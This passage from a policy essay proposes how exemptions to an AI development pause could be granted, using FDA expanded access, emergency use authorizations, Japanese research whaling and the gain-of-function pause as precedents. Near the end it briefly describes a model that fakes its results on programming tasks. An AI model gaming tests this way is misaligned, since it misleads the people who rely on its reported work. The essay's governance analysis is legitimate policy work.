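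If the applicant picks the tasks for the comparison, it can choose the few on which the released model fails. Officials should draw the sample themselves from past work and set the pass mark before running the test. They should also decide which factors besides accuracy count. A released model might be accurate enough but too slow, or its maker might lack the capacity to serve a national health service, which would make the model "unavailable" in the FDA's sense.

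Before getting permission to train a new model, an applicant should also show that no existing model would meet the need, including models that companies have built but not released. If one would, the applicant needs only permission to use it.

**Is this the smallest system that would work?** An applicant who has shown that no released model will do has not shown a need for the strongest model in existence, with internet access, for an unlimited time. Officials can start with the weakest paused model and move up until one can do the task. They can then remove whatever the task does not need, such as the ability to run code, and limit how many people may use the model and for how long. The nearest medical equivalent is the dose. The FDA does not usually authorize expanded access to a drug for an unspecified period, because it cannot weigh the risks without knowing the planned dose and duration.

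For training, the smallest system might be a narrow model built from scratch on medical images, or a modest amount of extra training on an existing model. But a weaker model may miss tumours that a stronger one would find. Officials should weigh those mistakes as the FDA weighs toxicity, and sometimes the larger model will be the right choice.

### Do the tests favour large applicants?

Every one of these tests costs money. A large hospital network has engineers to run comparisons and lawyers to describe the results, while a rural clinic may have neither. The security requirements widen the gap because protecting a model well is expensive. The FDA's 2009 rule on expanded access to experimental drugs was meant partly to reduce similar inequities, which depended on how sophisticated a patient's hospital or clinic was. The agency also wanted to address complaints that access had gone mainly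 to people with cancer or HIV.

However, critics had blamed that earlier unfairness partly on the lack of criteria. Without written tests, officials will still have to choose who qualifies, and well-connected firms will have an advantage. Written tests at least let a small applicant see what it has to prove, though it may not hear about them. Commenters on the 2009 rule pointed out that few doctors or patients read federal regulations. The FDA agreed that the rule alone would not be enough and promised a publicity campaign.

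A regulator can also make applying less work. Gottlieb told Congress that the form for a single patient took about 45 minutes and needed one attachment, down from as many as eight. Persuading the company and getting an ethics review take additional time. The form can be short because the FDA usually already has the company's technical data, which the doctor can refer to with the company's permission. An AI regulator could copy this by having the developer file its safety tests and security arrangements once for each model. A clinic would then only have to describe its need and how it would control access.

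The regulator could also run the comparisons and publish them. If a released model reads chest scans as well as the paused one, that finding would apply to every hospital that asks, and small clinics wouldn't have to pay for their own comparison. Clinics with similar needs could apply together, as the FDA already combines similar patients.

Large applicants deserve part of their advantage, because an organisation that cannot protect a dangerous model puts other people at risk. But a clinic that sends its questions to the developer's servers never holds the weights, so it does not need the security of a company that does. Letting small users qualify for this kind of access would spare them much of the expense. The test for the smallest sufficient system may also help them, since a clinic that wants help reading scans is asking for much less than a drug company that wants a new general model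 for chemistry.

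## Choosing who grants the exemption

An applicant, a supplier and an official may reach different answers when they apply the same criteria. Under expanded access, a doctor, the drug's maker, the FDA and an ethics board must all agree to a request for a single patient.

### One patient's request, step by step

The doctor first asks the company for the drug, though some doctors are unwilling to, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Working Group on Compassionate Use & Preapproval Access, based at New York University. If the company agrees, it gives the doctor a letter of authorization, which lets the FDA consult the confidential data the company has already filed. The doctor sends this letter to the FDA with a short form. An ethics board, either a hospital committee or an independent body, reviews the treatment plan and the patient's consent form. The company then ships the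 drug, and the doctor later reports the results to the FDA.

The table shows how long each decision takes. The deadlines come from the FDA's guidance. The figures for the FDA's measured speed come from *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The five-day figure is one company's entry in a directory run by the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA.

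| Gatekeeper | Ordinary request | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Company | No legal deadline; one firm lists five business days | No legal deadline |
| FDA | Up to 30 days; the median in 2012–15 was 3 days for drugs and 19 for biological products such as gene therapies | By telephone, usually within hours |
| Ethics board | Must approve before treatment starts, but one member may decide | The doctor must report the use within 5 working days |

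The company has the most freedom, because the FDA cannot compel it to supply a drug. A 2016 law requires the company to publish its policy on requests, including its general criteria and how soon it expects to acknowledge a request, but the company can still refuse every request.

If the FDA doesn't act on a request within 30 days, treatment may begin. If the company adds the patient to its existing research file, treatment can start as soon as the FDA has the plan and the ethics board has approved it, though the FDA can still halt treatment. Refusals took longer than approvals in GAO's figures. The median refusal of an ordinary single-patient drug request took 25.5 days. Officials may have spent the extra time asking the doctor for more information, or the weaker applications may have waited longer.

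Ethics boards often caused delays. GAO heard that some see such a request only once every few years, and some kept demanding the FDA's old, longer form after the agency had replaced it. The FDA now lets the chair or one designated member decide on a request for a single patient, and the doctor asks for this by ticking a box. The full board still has to meet for groups of patients.

In an emergency, the doctor telephones the FDA, which can authorize treatment on the spot. The doctor then has 15 working days to send the written request. This procedure is for acute crises, so a doctor can't normally use it for a drug meant to slow a chronic disease. The company and the FDA must still agree before treatment, and the patient must normally consent, but the ethics board reviews the case afterwards. A second emergency use of the same drug at the same hospital would normally need the board's approval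 in advance, but the FDA does not intend to refuse a second use just because there was no time to get that approval.

### What a 99% approval rate can tell us

According to GAO, the FDA allowed 5,697 of the 5,753 expanded access requests it reviewed in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, or 99%. In fiscal year 2023, the latest year in the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*, the agency allowed 2,362 of 2,398 requests for drugs and biological products, or 98.5%. It allowed all 793 emergency requests but only 48 of the 56 requests for groups of patients, or 86%.

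Officials who approve nearly every request may not be reviewing them carefully, but FDA staff tried to show that their agency was. Jarow, Lemery and Bugin, in *Ten-Year Experience for the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, Part 2* (2017), examined almost 9,000 requests from a ten-year period, of which the agency had turned down 62. In emergencies, it usually refused because the patient was stable on current treatment. In other cases, its reasons included unsafe doses, evidence that the drug did not work for that use, and incomplete applications.

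Jarow and colleagues also read a random sample of 150 non-emergency single-patient requests that the FDA had allowed. In 11% of these, the agency had recommended changes to the dose, the safety monitoring or the consent form. With a sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 17%. If it was still 11% in 2023, the FDA suggested changes for about 170 patients that year, while it refused only 28 single-patient requests. The approval rate would then miss most of the agency's influence. Jarow and colleagues were judging their own agency, but they rightly point out that the FDA can draw on data about a drug that the patient's doctor may never see.

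The agency does refuse when it gets a run of bad requests. In fiscal year 2018, its centre for biological products allowed only 52 of 123 ordinary single-patient requests. The FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data Archive* explains that many of the 123 were for one product, which the agency judged too risky or too poorly documented. Without that product, the centre's approval rate was 91%, which implies that the product accounted for about 66 of the requests.

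The rate is probably so high mainly because most weak or unwelcome requests end before they reach the FDA. In 2017 the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported the FDA's view that companies deny most requests, often citing supply or safety. Suppose 1,000 patients ask, companies refuse 600, and the FDA allows 99% of the rest. Then 396 patients, or about 40%, get the drug, but the FDA's published rate is still 99%. GAO found little information on how many requests companies turn down, so nobody has the real figures. Patients whose doctors never ask are not counted anywhere. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access INDs* reports critics' view that barriers keep vast numbers of patients from requesting access.

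There is even less data on harm. The FDA told GAO that it did not record how many patients group programmes had treated, so nobody could calculate a rate of injury. GAO cites a study of ten years of records that found only two cases in which harm to an expanded access patient contributed to a "clinical hold", an FDA order that stops trials of a drug. That should reassure companies, some of which told GAO that they feared such holds. But it is weak evidence of how often patients were harmed, since the FDA would not halt a drug's development over every injury to a very sick person.

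An AI regulator that published only its approval rate would leave the same doubts. It should also publish how many requests developers turned down, how many it changed and how many applicants gave up. It could test itself by having auditors submit a few fake applications that ought to fail.

### Taking the FDA out of the decision

Supporters of right-to-try laws thought the need for FDA permission was the obstacle. The Goldwater Institute (2016), the think tank that designed the model law, argued that the expanded access process was so bureaucratic that it was bound to fail most patients. Its president, Olsen (2016), told a Senate committee that terminal patients in some states could get drugs to end their lives but not to save them. According to GAO, 37 states had passed laws like the institute's model by June 2017.

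The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 took the FDA and ethics boards out of the decision, leaving only the doctor and the company as gatekeepers. As *Promoting Patient Interests in Implementing the Federal Right to Try Act* (2021) explains, the act also exempted drugs provided under it from the FDA's strict rules on informed consent and reporting of harm.

Few companies have used the Right to Try Act. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 products from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. One product could have gone to many patients. Companies must tell the FDA how many patients they treated, under the FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022), but the public table does not include those numbers. RAPS's *Right to Try One Year Later* found two known patients after the first year, whereas more than 1,000 people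 had obtained drugs through expanded access in fiscal year 2018.

The most likely explanation is that companies' reluctance was always the tighter limit, since both routes depend on the manufacturer's consent, as GAO noted in 2019. Supporters had argued that companies refused because they feared lawsuits and thought a patient's bad reaction would count against the drug. The Act addressed both fears. It restricted the FDA's use of patients' outcomes in reviewing a drug, and the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* describes a "no liability" clause for companies that supply one. Use still barely rose, so either those fears were not the main problem or the protections did not remove them.

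Companies had other reasons to refuse, which the Act didn't address. Manufacturers told GAO that they might have only enough of a drug for their trials, or that patients who could be sure of getting it would stop volunteering for trials where they might get a placebo. One manufacturer wondered whether supplying one patient would oblige it to supply everyone.

Some companies also want the FDA involved. Alison Bateman-House, an ethicist at New York University, told RAPS that if a patient dies, a company can say the FDA had agreed to the treatment. Bateman-House had not yet met a company that called the agency's involvement unnecessary. Without the agency, companies take all the blame for refusing access, according to *Posting Preapproval Access Policies Could Help Prevent 'Blame And Shame'*, from the trade publication Citeline. Zaich (2019), in *An Examination of the Right to Try Act of 2017*,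 expected most companies to keep using expanded access.

*Right to Try Turns Two* (Lopez, 2020) marked the law's second anniversary by describing its positive effects and telling the story of Matt Bellina, a patient who attended the signing. Supporters can argue that a right is worth having even if few people use it, and that getting a drug sooner to a handful of patients is a real gain. They can also point out that the FDA shortened its form in 2016, while states were passing these laws, although GAO attributes that change to complaints from patients and doctors. The record mostly shows that removing a regulator changes little when the remaining gatekeeper is reluctant, and it doesn't show that the law did much damage.

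In 2015 the drug company Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, had many requests for an experimental cancer drug. To allocate it fairly, Janssen asked an outside committee of doctors, ethicists and patient representatives, organised by New York University, to review the requests without seeing the patients' names. Over six months the committee recommended approving 60 of 76 requests, and GAO reports that Janssen approved all 60. Janssen kept the final decision, so the committee's influence depended on the company choosing to follow its advice.

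### When the gatekeeper wants the exception

A drug company often has reasons to refuse a request, but the international ban on commercial whaling shows what can happen when whoever grants the exemptions has reasons to approve them.

The whaling convention of 1946 lets each member government issue its own permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and set the conditions. The members' Scientific Committee comments on proposed permits but cannot block them. After the ban on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s, Japan began issuing research permits for the Antarctic. Its first programme there killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. The second, JARPA II, began in 2005 with an annual target of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. The convention requires governments to use whales killed for research, and Japan sold the meat.

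In 2010, Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over JARPA II, Japan's whaling programme in the Antarctic. Japan argued that the whaling convention left the decision on research permits to the government that issued them. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the court ruled by twelve votes to four that JARPA II's permits were not for purposes of scientific research. It held that a government's own view of its purpose could not settle the question, and asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims.

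They found several signs that it was not. Japan had barely considered methods that did not kill whales. It caught no humpbacks and very few fin whales, and took only 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season, yet it did not revise the aims that were supposed to require larger catches. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales.

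The Court could intervene because the treaty stated a purpose that judges could test. But its ruling came almost four years after Australia's application and had limited effect. Japan cancelled JARPA II, then started a new Antarctic programme in 2015 with a quota of 333 minke whales. It also withdrew disputes over marine life from the Court's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, though it stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

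The US government's funding pause on gain-of-function research was a less blatant case. In October 2014 it stopped new federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The head of the agency funding a project could exempt it if the work was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. According to a *New York Times* count at the time, the pause stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, before the pause ended in December 2017.

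That is nearly half, but it doesn't prove that the NIH was lax. MERS was killing people, and ordinary mice do not catch it, so researchers needed to adapt the virus or the mice before they could test treatments. The weakness was that the NIH had already chosen and paid for these projects when it judged whether they were urgent enough to continue.

A funder in that position can also decide that a project falls outside the pause, and that decision never appears in a count of exceptions. In 2016 NIH staff questioned whether the pause covered a grant to EcoHealth Alliance for work on bat coronaviruses. After the organisation argued that it did not, the NIH agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a modified virus grew much faster than the original. Nobody outside the agency had to approve this decision. *The Intercept* published the correspondence in 2021.

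The policy that replaced the pause sent the riskiest proposals to a review group in the health department, above the NIH, but the funding agency still chose which proposals to send.

### Who should decide for AI

A developer that makes exceptions to its own pause is in a position more like Japan's than a drug company's, because using a stronger model speeds up its research and releasing one brings in money. Anthropic's November measures leave all such decisions to the company, including when its misuse classifiers are good enough to resume general releases. Constantin reports that Amodei calls the 14-day waiting period an experiment that may grow longer, but the company could also shorten it or decide that a particular model does not count. The low use of the Right to Try Act is therefore no reason to expect AI developers to show restraint if a law let them make their own exceptions.

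The developer should still have a say, because it usually knows the model best and forcing it to supply a model it considers unsafe would be foolish. Its consent should be necessary but not enough, as a drug company's is under expanded access. An outsider should also have to agree, and there are three main candidates.

A regulator's refusal can be legally binding. A regulator can also compare applications from every developer, much as the FDA can draw on data that a patient's doctor lacks. Its weaknesses are a shortage of expert staff and the risk of favouritism, as with the unexplained selection of firms in June. A government may also want to use the paused model itself. An agency that hopes to use a model, or that funds the research in question, should not decide the exemption request, because it would face the same problem as the NIH.

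Licensed evaluators would be private organizations that the government authorizes to examine applications. They could hire specialists faster than a ministry can, and several could share the work. But if applicants choose and pay their evaluator, evaluators may compete by being lenient. Ethics boards have had this problem. In 2009 GAO investigators sent three private boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel on people. Two rejected it, and the third, Coast IRB, approved it. The regulator could reduce the danger by choosing each applicant's evaluator, paying evaluators from a common fund and requiring applicants to disclose earlier refusals.

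An evaluator embedded in the company could see violations that might leave no trace outside it, such as the developer using a new model in its own research during the waiting period. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and limits how long each may stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the operator. AI evaluators would need the same protection, and should work for the regulator or a licensed body, not the developer. Even so, someone who works alongside the applicants every day is better placed to check facts than to refuse requests for exemptions.

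The combination can vary with the size of the request. If a clinic wants to send questions to an existing model on the developer's servers, the regulator could copy the FDA's default and let the request take effect after 30 days unless officials object. A request to train a more capable system, or to hold a dangerous model's weights, should need explicit approval, because outsiders bear the risk. When the developer wants the exemption, the embedded evaluator should establish the facts and the regulator should decide. The rule should also let the regulator, not the developer, decide whether an activity falls under the pause.

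A company that pauses voluntarily has no regulator to grant exemptions, but it could set up a committee like Janssen's. The members should not own shares in the company or depend on it for their main income, and they should see requests from inside the company as well as from customers. The company could promise in advance to publish the committee's recommendation on each exemption, with sensitive details removed, and to explain any decision that goes against the recommendation.

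## Emergency exemptions and how they end

A regulator that can take 30 days over a request is too slow for a hospital whose computers are already under attack. American drug law handles urgent cases through emergency use authorization (EUA), which Congress created in 2003 and the FDA used hundreds of times during COVID-19. Officials granted some of these exemptions within a day and took years to end others.

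### The steps from emergency to permission

Section 564 of the drug law, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (2021), sets out the procedure. It starts when a cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency, or "a significant potential" for one. The Secretary of Homeland Security can make this determination for a domestic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, the Secretary of Defense for a threat to US forces, and the health secretary for a public health emergency that affects national security. A formal finding that an agent is a material threat to the country can also start the procedure.

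The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations for a type of product, such as diagnostic tests. The declaration only lets the FDA authorize individual products, which must still meet the criteria on evidence, risk and alternatives.

The FDA expects to decide within hours or days if it has already reviewed the data, so it encourages companies to send their data before an emergency. It can also authorize a product in advance, because some treatments have to reach people within hours of exposure.

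As far as practicable, the FDA must set conditions on each authorization to ensure that doctors and recipients learn the known risks, and that makers of unapproved products keep records and report harm. It may also restrict who distributes a product, who receives it and how the company advertises it. The agency can't force a company to supply a product, but the only maker of an unapproved product must tell the FDA if it does not intend to supply it.

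The FDA can revoke the authorization for one product, for example because new evidence shows that the product does not work. The health secretary can also terminate the declaration, which ends every authorization that depends on it, but must first give enough notice for companies to take back or dispose of unapproved products. In either case, a patient who has already started treatment may continue if their doctor thinks it necessary.

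### An emergency with no expiry date

The declaration that lets the FDA issue EUAs is separate from a public health emergency declaration, which lets the health department make grants and sign contracts, among other things. According to the FDA's *FAQs*, a public health emergency lapses after 90 days unless the health secretary extends it, and it does not allow the FDA to issue EUAs. The EUA declaration generally lasts until the secretary ends it.

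Until 2013, a declaration allowing emergency use authorizations expired after a year unless the secretary of health and human services renewed it, and a declaration based on public health required a formal public health emergency. Congress removed both limits. Instead, once an authorization has lasted more than a year, the secretary must write to the company explaining what is preventing normal approval and how to overcome it.

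In March 2023, the health secretary amended the finding behind the emergency use authorization (EUA) declarations to cover a "significant potential" for an emergency as well as an actual one. When the secretary let the COVID-19 public health emergency end on 11 May, the authorizations continued, and the FDA could still issue new ones.

### Four decisions during COVID-19

The first case is hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug. President Trump promoted it and a related drug, chloroquine, at a press briefing on 19 March 2020. The health secretary's declaration covering COVID-19 drugs took effect on 27 March. The next day BARDA, an office that develops emergency medicines, asked the FDA to authorize both drugs, and the FDA agreed the same day. BARDA and the FDA are both part of the health department, whose secretary had made the declaration.

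The evidence behind the authorization was thin. In its letter ending the authorization, the FDA (2020) listed laboratory studies, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified comparison group, and a non-randomized French study of 20 patients. The agency had limited the drugs to hospital patients who could not join a trial. It also had a practical reason to act, since doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely and supplies for approved uses and trials were under strain.

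On 15 June, 79 days later, the FDA revoked the authorization, again on the day BARDA asked. A large randomized trial had found no benefit, and there were continuing reports of serious heart problems. The FDA had also rechecked the early laboratory studies, which it already had in March, and concluded that the recommended doses were probably too low to affect the virus. BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* points out that the revocation came more than six weeks after the agency first raised safety concerns.

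For antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, the FDA went further and let companies start selling without permission. From 16 March 2020 a company could sell a test if it had checked the test itself, notified the FDA and stated on the label that the agency had not reviewed it. Well over a hundred tests reached the market, some of them inaccurate, and some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval. On 4 May the FDA gave companies ten business days to apply for an EUA and said that a test should detect at least 90% of past infections and give a negative result to at least 95% of people who had never had the virus.

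Even at those levels, many of a test's positive results are wrong when few people have had the disease. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have been infected. The test would correctly identify 45 of them but also give a positive result to about 48 of the other 950. More than half of the people who tested positive, and who might think they were immune, would never have been infected. In 2021 Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials responsible for these tests, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the March policy had been flawed.

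The third case is convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from people who have recovered. The FDA authorized it for hospital patients on 23 August 2020, a day after Trump accused the agency of delaying treatments until after the election. At the announcement, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn said plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with COVID-19.

Hahn had misread a relative difference as an absolute one. In a study led by the Mayo Clinic, 8.9% of patients who received plasma rich in antibodies died within seven days, against 13.7% of those whose plasma had few. The first rate is 35% lower than the second, but the absolute difference is 4.8 percentage points, or about five fewer deaths per 100 patients. Even this figure only compares two kinds of plasma, because there was no untreated group. Hahn apologised the next day.

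The FDA narrowed the authorization in February 2021 to plasma with high antibody levels, and in December 2021 to patients with weakened immune systems. It has since revoked the authorization. By then, wide use outside trials had made it harder to learn whether plasma worked.

For vaccines, the FDA set a much higher bar than the statute did. It wanted a trial to show at least 50% efficacy, with a statistical margin of error that ruled out anything below 30%. In October 2020 it added that companies should follow at least half of the trial's participants for two months or more after their last dose. Millions of healthy people would take these vaccines, and the agency wanted time to see side effects, most of which appear within about six weeks. Trump called the rule a political hit job because it made a vaccine before the election less likely.

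Pfizer's trial easily passed. In two groups of roughly equal size, 8 vaccinated and 162 unvaccinated people fell ill, an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95%. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November 2020 and applied for authorization on 20 November, so waiting for the safety data delayed the application by at most eleven days. The FDA authorized the vaccine on 11 December. More than a thousand Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 at the time, although few doses would have been available at first.

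Hydroxychloroquine and the vaccines faced the same statutory test, which was whether it was reasonable to believe the product "may be effective". Hydroxychloroquine passed on laboratory studies and two reports covering about 120 patients, while the vaccines needed trials with tens of thousands. The vaccines needed more evidence because of the FDA's own standard, which it published before it had any vaccine results to argue about.

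### What has ended and what remains

On 27 August 2025 the FDA revoked the emergency use authorisations for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines, according to RAPS. The approvals that replaced them covered fewer people. pharmaphorum's *FDA ends emergency COVID authorisations, issues narrow approvals* says the new Pfizer and Moderna shots were approved only for people over 65 or at higher risk. Pfizer's approval also started at age five, so younger children lost that vaccine altogether.

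The other COVID-19 authorizations are now ending too. On 29 June 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., determined that the emergency no longer justified them. The department's reason, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), is that approved treatments are now widely available. The three declarations for devices, such as tests and masks, end on 26 December 2026, and the one for drugs ends on 29 June 2027. Until then, some products depend on the exemption. Paxlovid, an antiviral pill, has full approval for certain adults but only an emergency authorization for adolescents, according to the FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page.

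Authorizations for smaller threats have lasted even longer. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page lists a test for H7N9 bird flu from April 2013 as current, along with tests for Ebola from 2014. In 2024 the health secretary widened the finding behind the bird flu test to cover all influenza A viruses with pandemic potential.

| Emergency measure | Began | Ended or due to end | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
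| Hydroxychloroquine authorization | 28 March 2020 | 15 June 2020 | 79 days |
| Pfizer vaccine authorization | 11 December 2020 | 27 August 2025 | 4.7 years |
| Declaration for COVID-19 tests | 4 February 2020 | 26 December 2026 | 6.9 years |
| Declaration for COVID-19 drugs | 27 March 2020 | 29 June 2027 | 7.3 years |
| H7N9 test authorization | 22 April 2013 | No date set | 13.6 years so far |

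Kennedy, quoted by RT, a magazine for respiratory therapists, called emergency authorities "temporary and targeted". The dates don't fit that description well, but a long exemption isn't necessarily an abuse. A test for a rare virus may never sell well enough to cover the cost of full approval, and a laboratory that keeps one ready does little harm. A powerful AI model is different, because every extra year of emergency access gives thieves another year to try to steal it.

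### Who may declare an AI emergency

Suppose a deployment pause is in force, and attackers are exploiting a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use. Defenders want to use a paused model to find and repair the flaw. An emergency clause has to let somebody approve this quickly, and that person will be under pressure to approve many other requests.

The emergency authorization of hydroxychloroquine shows the danger of letting the party that wants an exception declare the emergency. The president wanted the drug, one part of the health department made emergency authorization possible, another applied for it, and a third approved it. Parasidis and colleagues describe political pressure on health officials throughout the pandemic. Companies and patients would have had little chance of stopping the authorization in court, because section 564 commits these decisions "to agency discretion",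 which leaves judges almost no room to review them.

The list of qualifying emergencies can also grow. In 2017 Congress added "imminently life-threatening" risks to US forces from agents other than chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ones. A declaration of 31 August 2026, recorded in the Federal Register, opens the EUA route to battlefield painkillers for injuries from firearms and explosives, provided the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) has identified and supports the drugs. Wounded soldiers may well need better painkillers, but gunshot wounds are a permanent feature of war, and the department that wants the drugs also determines whether there is an emergency.

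An AI clause should therefore assign two decisions to separate bodies. A health or cybersecurity agency could find that an emergency exists, and the regulator would decide who gets which model. An agency that wants to use a model should have to get that finding from another body. A developer should never be able to declare an emergency that lets it resume its own training.

Splitting the work among agencies offers limited protection when they all answer to the same president. Publishing rules in advance may protect a gatekeeper better. Once the FDA had published its two-month follow-up requirement for vaccines, it could have dropped it only in full view of the public. An AI regulator could likewise publish, before any crisis, the security checks and tests that even an emergency user must pass.

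The clause should also define an emergency in terms that an outsider can check. The US cybersecurity agency CISA already publishes a list of software flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. An entry on that list, together with evidence that an essential service depends on the software, is much harder to invent than a "significant potential" for a threat to national security. A court could then rule within days on whether the stated facts exist. The International Court of Justice similarly examined the facts of Japan's whaling instead of accepting Japan's account of its purpose. If the facts are secret, the judge could see them in private.

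The hardest emergency claim to handle is that a rival country is catching up. Almost any government could make this claim at almost any time, and granting it would end the pause for everyone. An emergency clause should expressly exclude it, and the agreement's withdrawal terms should cover it instead, because there other members can respond.

### The cost of a slow trigger

These safeguards all take time, and delay can lead to deaths. On 4 February 2020 the health secretary opened the EUA route for COVID-19 tests and the FDA authorized one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Many of the kits the CDC sent to state laboratories had a faulty component. Other laboratories had developed their own tests but could not use them without an EUA, and the FDA did not relax that rule until 29 February. An outbreak that doubles every five days would grow 32-fold in the 25 days between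 those dates.

Reviewing data in advance, as the FDA does, is the best way to be both quick and careful. Before any emergency, an AI regulator could vet hospitals' security teams and the maintainers of essential software, test the model version they would use, and agree on the conditions. Once an emergency was declared, it would only have to switch on access. A standing list of approved users would be a privilege in itself, and firms would compete to get onto it. To limit this, the regulator could publish the criteria and reopen the list every year, and being listed would give firms nothing until an emergency began. The regulator should clear users in advance but declare an emergency only when one happens. Authorizing access for an emergency that is only possible, as the FDA can, risks leaving the access in place for years, like the bird flu test that is still on an emergency list after 13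 years.

How sure officials need to be depends on what they are granting. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *B* the harm that access would prevent if it is, and *R* the expected harm to outsiders from granting access. Access is worth granting when *p* × *B* is greater than *R*, or when *p* is greater than *R*/*B*. Suppose access would save 100 lives in a real emergency. If defenders use the model on the developer's servers and two outsiders would be expected to die as a result, any probability above 2% is enough. If they want a copy of the weights and 60 outsiders would be expected to die, officials should be more than 60% sure. These numbers are invented, and real officials would have only rough guesses for *p*, *B* and *R*. But a single standard of evidence for every emergency request would be too strict for some or too loose for others. The ceiling on outsiders' risk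 should still apply.

### Starting before permission

Some emergencies leave no time for even a quick decision, so a drafter has to decide whether anyone may act first and seek approval afterward. The antibody tests are a warning against allowing this for any company that sends a notice. The FDA still used a narrower version of the policy during the 2022 mpox outbreak, when it published lists of laboratories that had notified it of tests they had developed themselves and stated that it had not reviewed their data. This version relied on laboratories with their own expertise and did not open the market to every manufacturer.

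For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to let users work through the developer's servers as soon as they notify the regulator, if the regulator has already checked them. The developer would have to keep full records of what they did. The regulator would have perhaps 72 hours to confirm or stop the use, and no response should count as a refusal. The FDA's 30-day rule for ordinary expanded access lets treatment begin if the agency doesn't respond, but the only person at much risk in that case is the patient, who has agreed to the treatment.

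Nobody should receive weights or begin a training run before getting permission, because neither can be reliably reversed. Emergencies will rarely justify training, since a new general model takes months to train and test, and most attacks are over by then. A long pandemic is the most likely exception, but it would also leave enough time for the ordinary application process.

### How long it lasts and what to undo

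A fixed end date with no renewal would be dangerous. If the COVID-19 drug declaration had expired permanently after one year, it would have ended in March 2021, when every COVID-19 vaccine in the United States depended on it. But letting the same official renew an exemption is a weak check, since health secretaries extended the public health emergency every three months for more than three years. Under MIRI's draft treaty, an emergency change to the training thresholds expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council confirms it. An AI emergency exemption could also last 30 days, and a body other than the one that granted it could decide on each renewal after reviewing what users did with the model and whether a released model could now do the work. After perhaps six months, anyone who still needed access would have to apply by the ordinary route.

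Products distributed under an exemption also remain after it ends. By 7 May 2020 the federal stockpile had shipped 28 million hydroxychloroquine tablets to states, and Roll Call's *States weigh what to do with millions of malaria pills* (2020) reported that it was unclear how many states and hospitals had received them. When the FDA revoked the authorization in June, 31 million tablets had gone out and 63 million remained in storage, according to Business Insider. Hydroxychloroquine could still go to patients with lupus or malaria, because the FDA had approved it for those diseases. The donated chloroquine had no approved use and could no longer legally be shipped. A regulator ending an AI exemption would have far less trouble if it knew where every copy of the model was and who had accounts, which is a reason to require record-keeping from the first day.

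How fast an AI exemption ends should depend on why it is ending. If the model turns out to be dangerous or a user has misused it, access should stop at once unless that would endanger someone, such as a patient in the middle of treatment. If the emergency has simply passed, users should get notice. COVID-19 device makers got 180 days and drug makers a year. The FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* says the agency does not intend to object if a device stays on sale after the deadline, provided the agency accepted the maker's application for normal marketing for review before then and has not yet decided on it. Device makers have had years to apply. For AI users, a few weeks' notice would probably be enough. A pending application should extend access only if the regulator agrees, because otherwise applicants will file weak ones to gain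 time.

A user who starts before getting permission and is then refused should have to do more than stop. The EU AI Act, which allows some urgent uses before authorization, requires the user to discard the results if the authority refuses. This makes sense for a list of suspects but not for a repair to hospital software, because removing the repair would make the software vulnerable again. An exemption in an AI pause could let users keep such repairs after an independent check but require them to delete everything else, including any model they trained on the paused model's answers.

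## Exempting safety research from a halt on development

Safety research is hard to exempt from a development pause because work that makes models safer often makes them more capable too. Suppose a company trains a model to stop faking its results on programming tasks. The model becomes more honest, but also a better programmer, and so more useful for building the next model. Testing has a similar problem, because testers have to get a model's best performance out of it to find out how dangerous it could be, and in doing so they learn how others could get that performance too.

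An inspector can't identify safety research by looking at the computers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, but have a harder time telling safety research from capability research. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, gives two reasons for the difficulty. A company knows far more about its own research than a regulator does, and most research is probably a mixture of the two kinds, so even an honest company could not sort it cleanly.

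Some safety researchers want to study existing models, which takes no new training. Others want to train an existing model further, perhaps to see whether they can remove a dangerous behavior. A few want to train a stronger model, because they think the worst dangers will appear only there. A drafter can be generous to researchers who study existing models but should be much more careful with those who want stronger ones. MIRI's list of approved training methods doesn't depend on a researcher's purpose, but it also wouldn't determine which experiments deserve an exemption.

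### A reserved share of computing, with the results published

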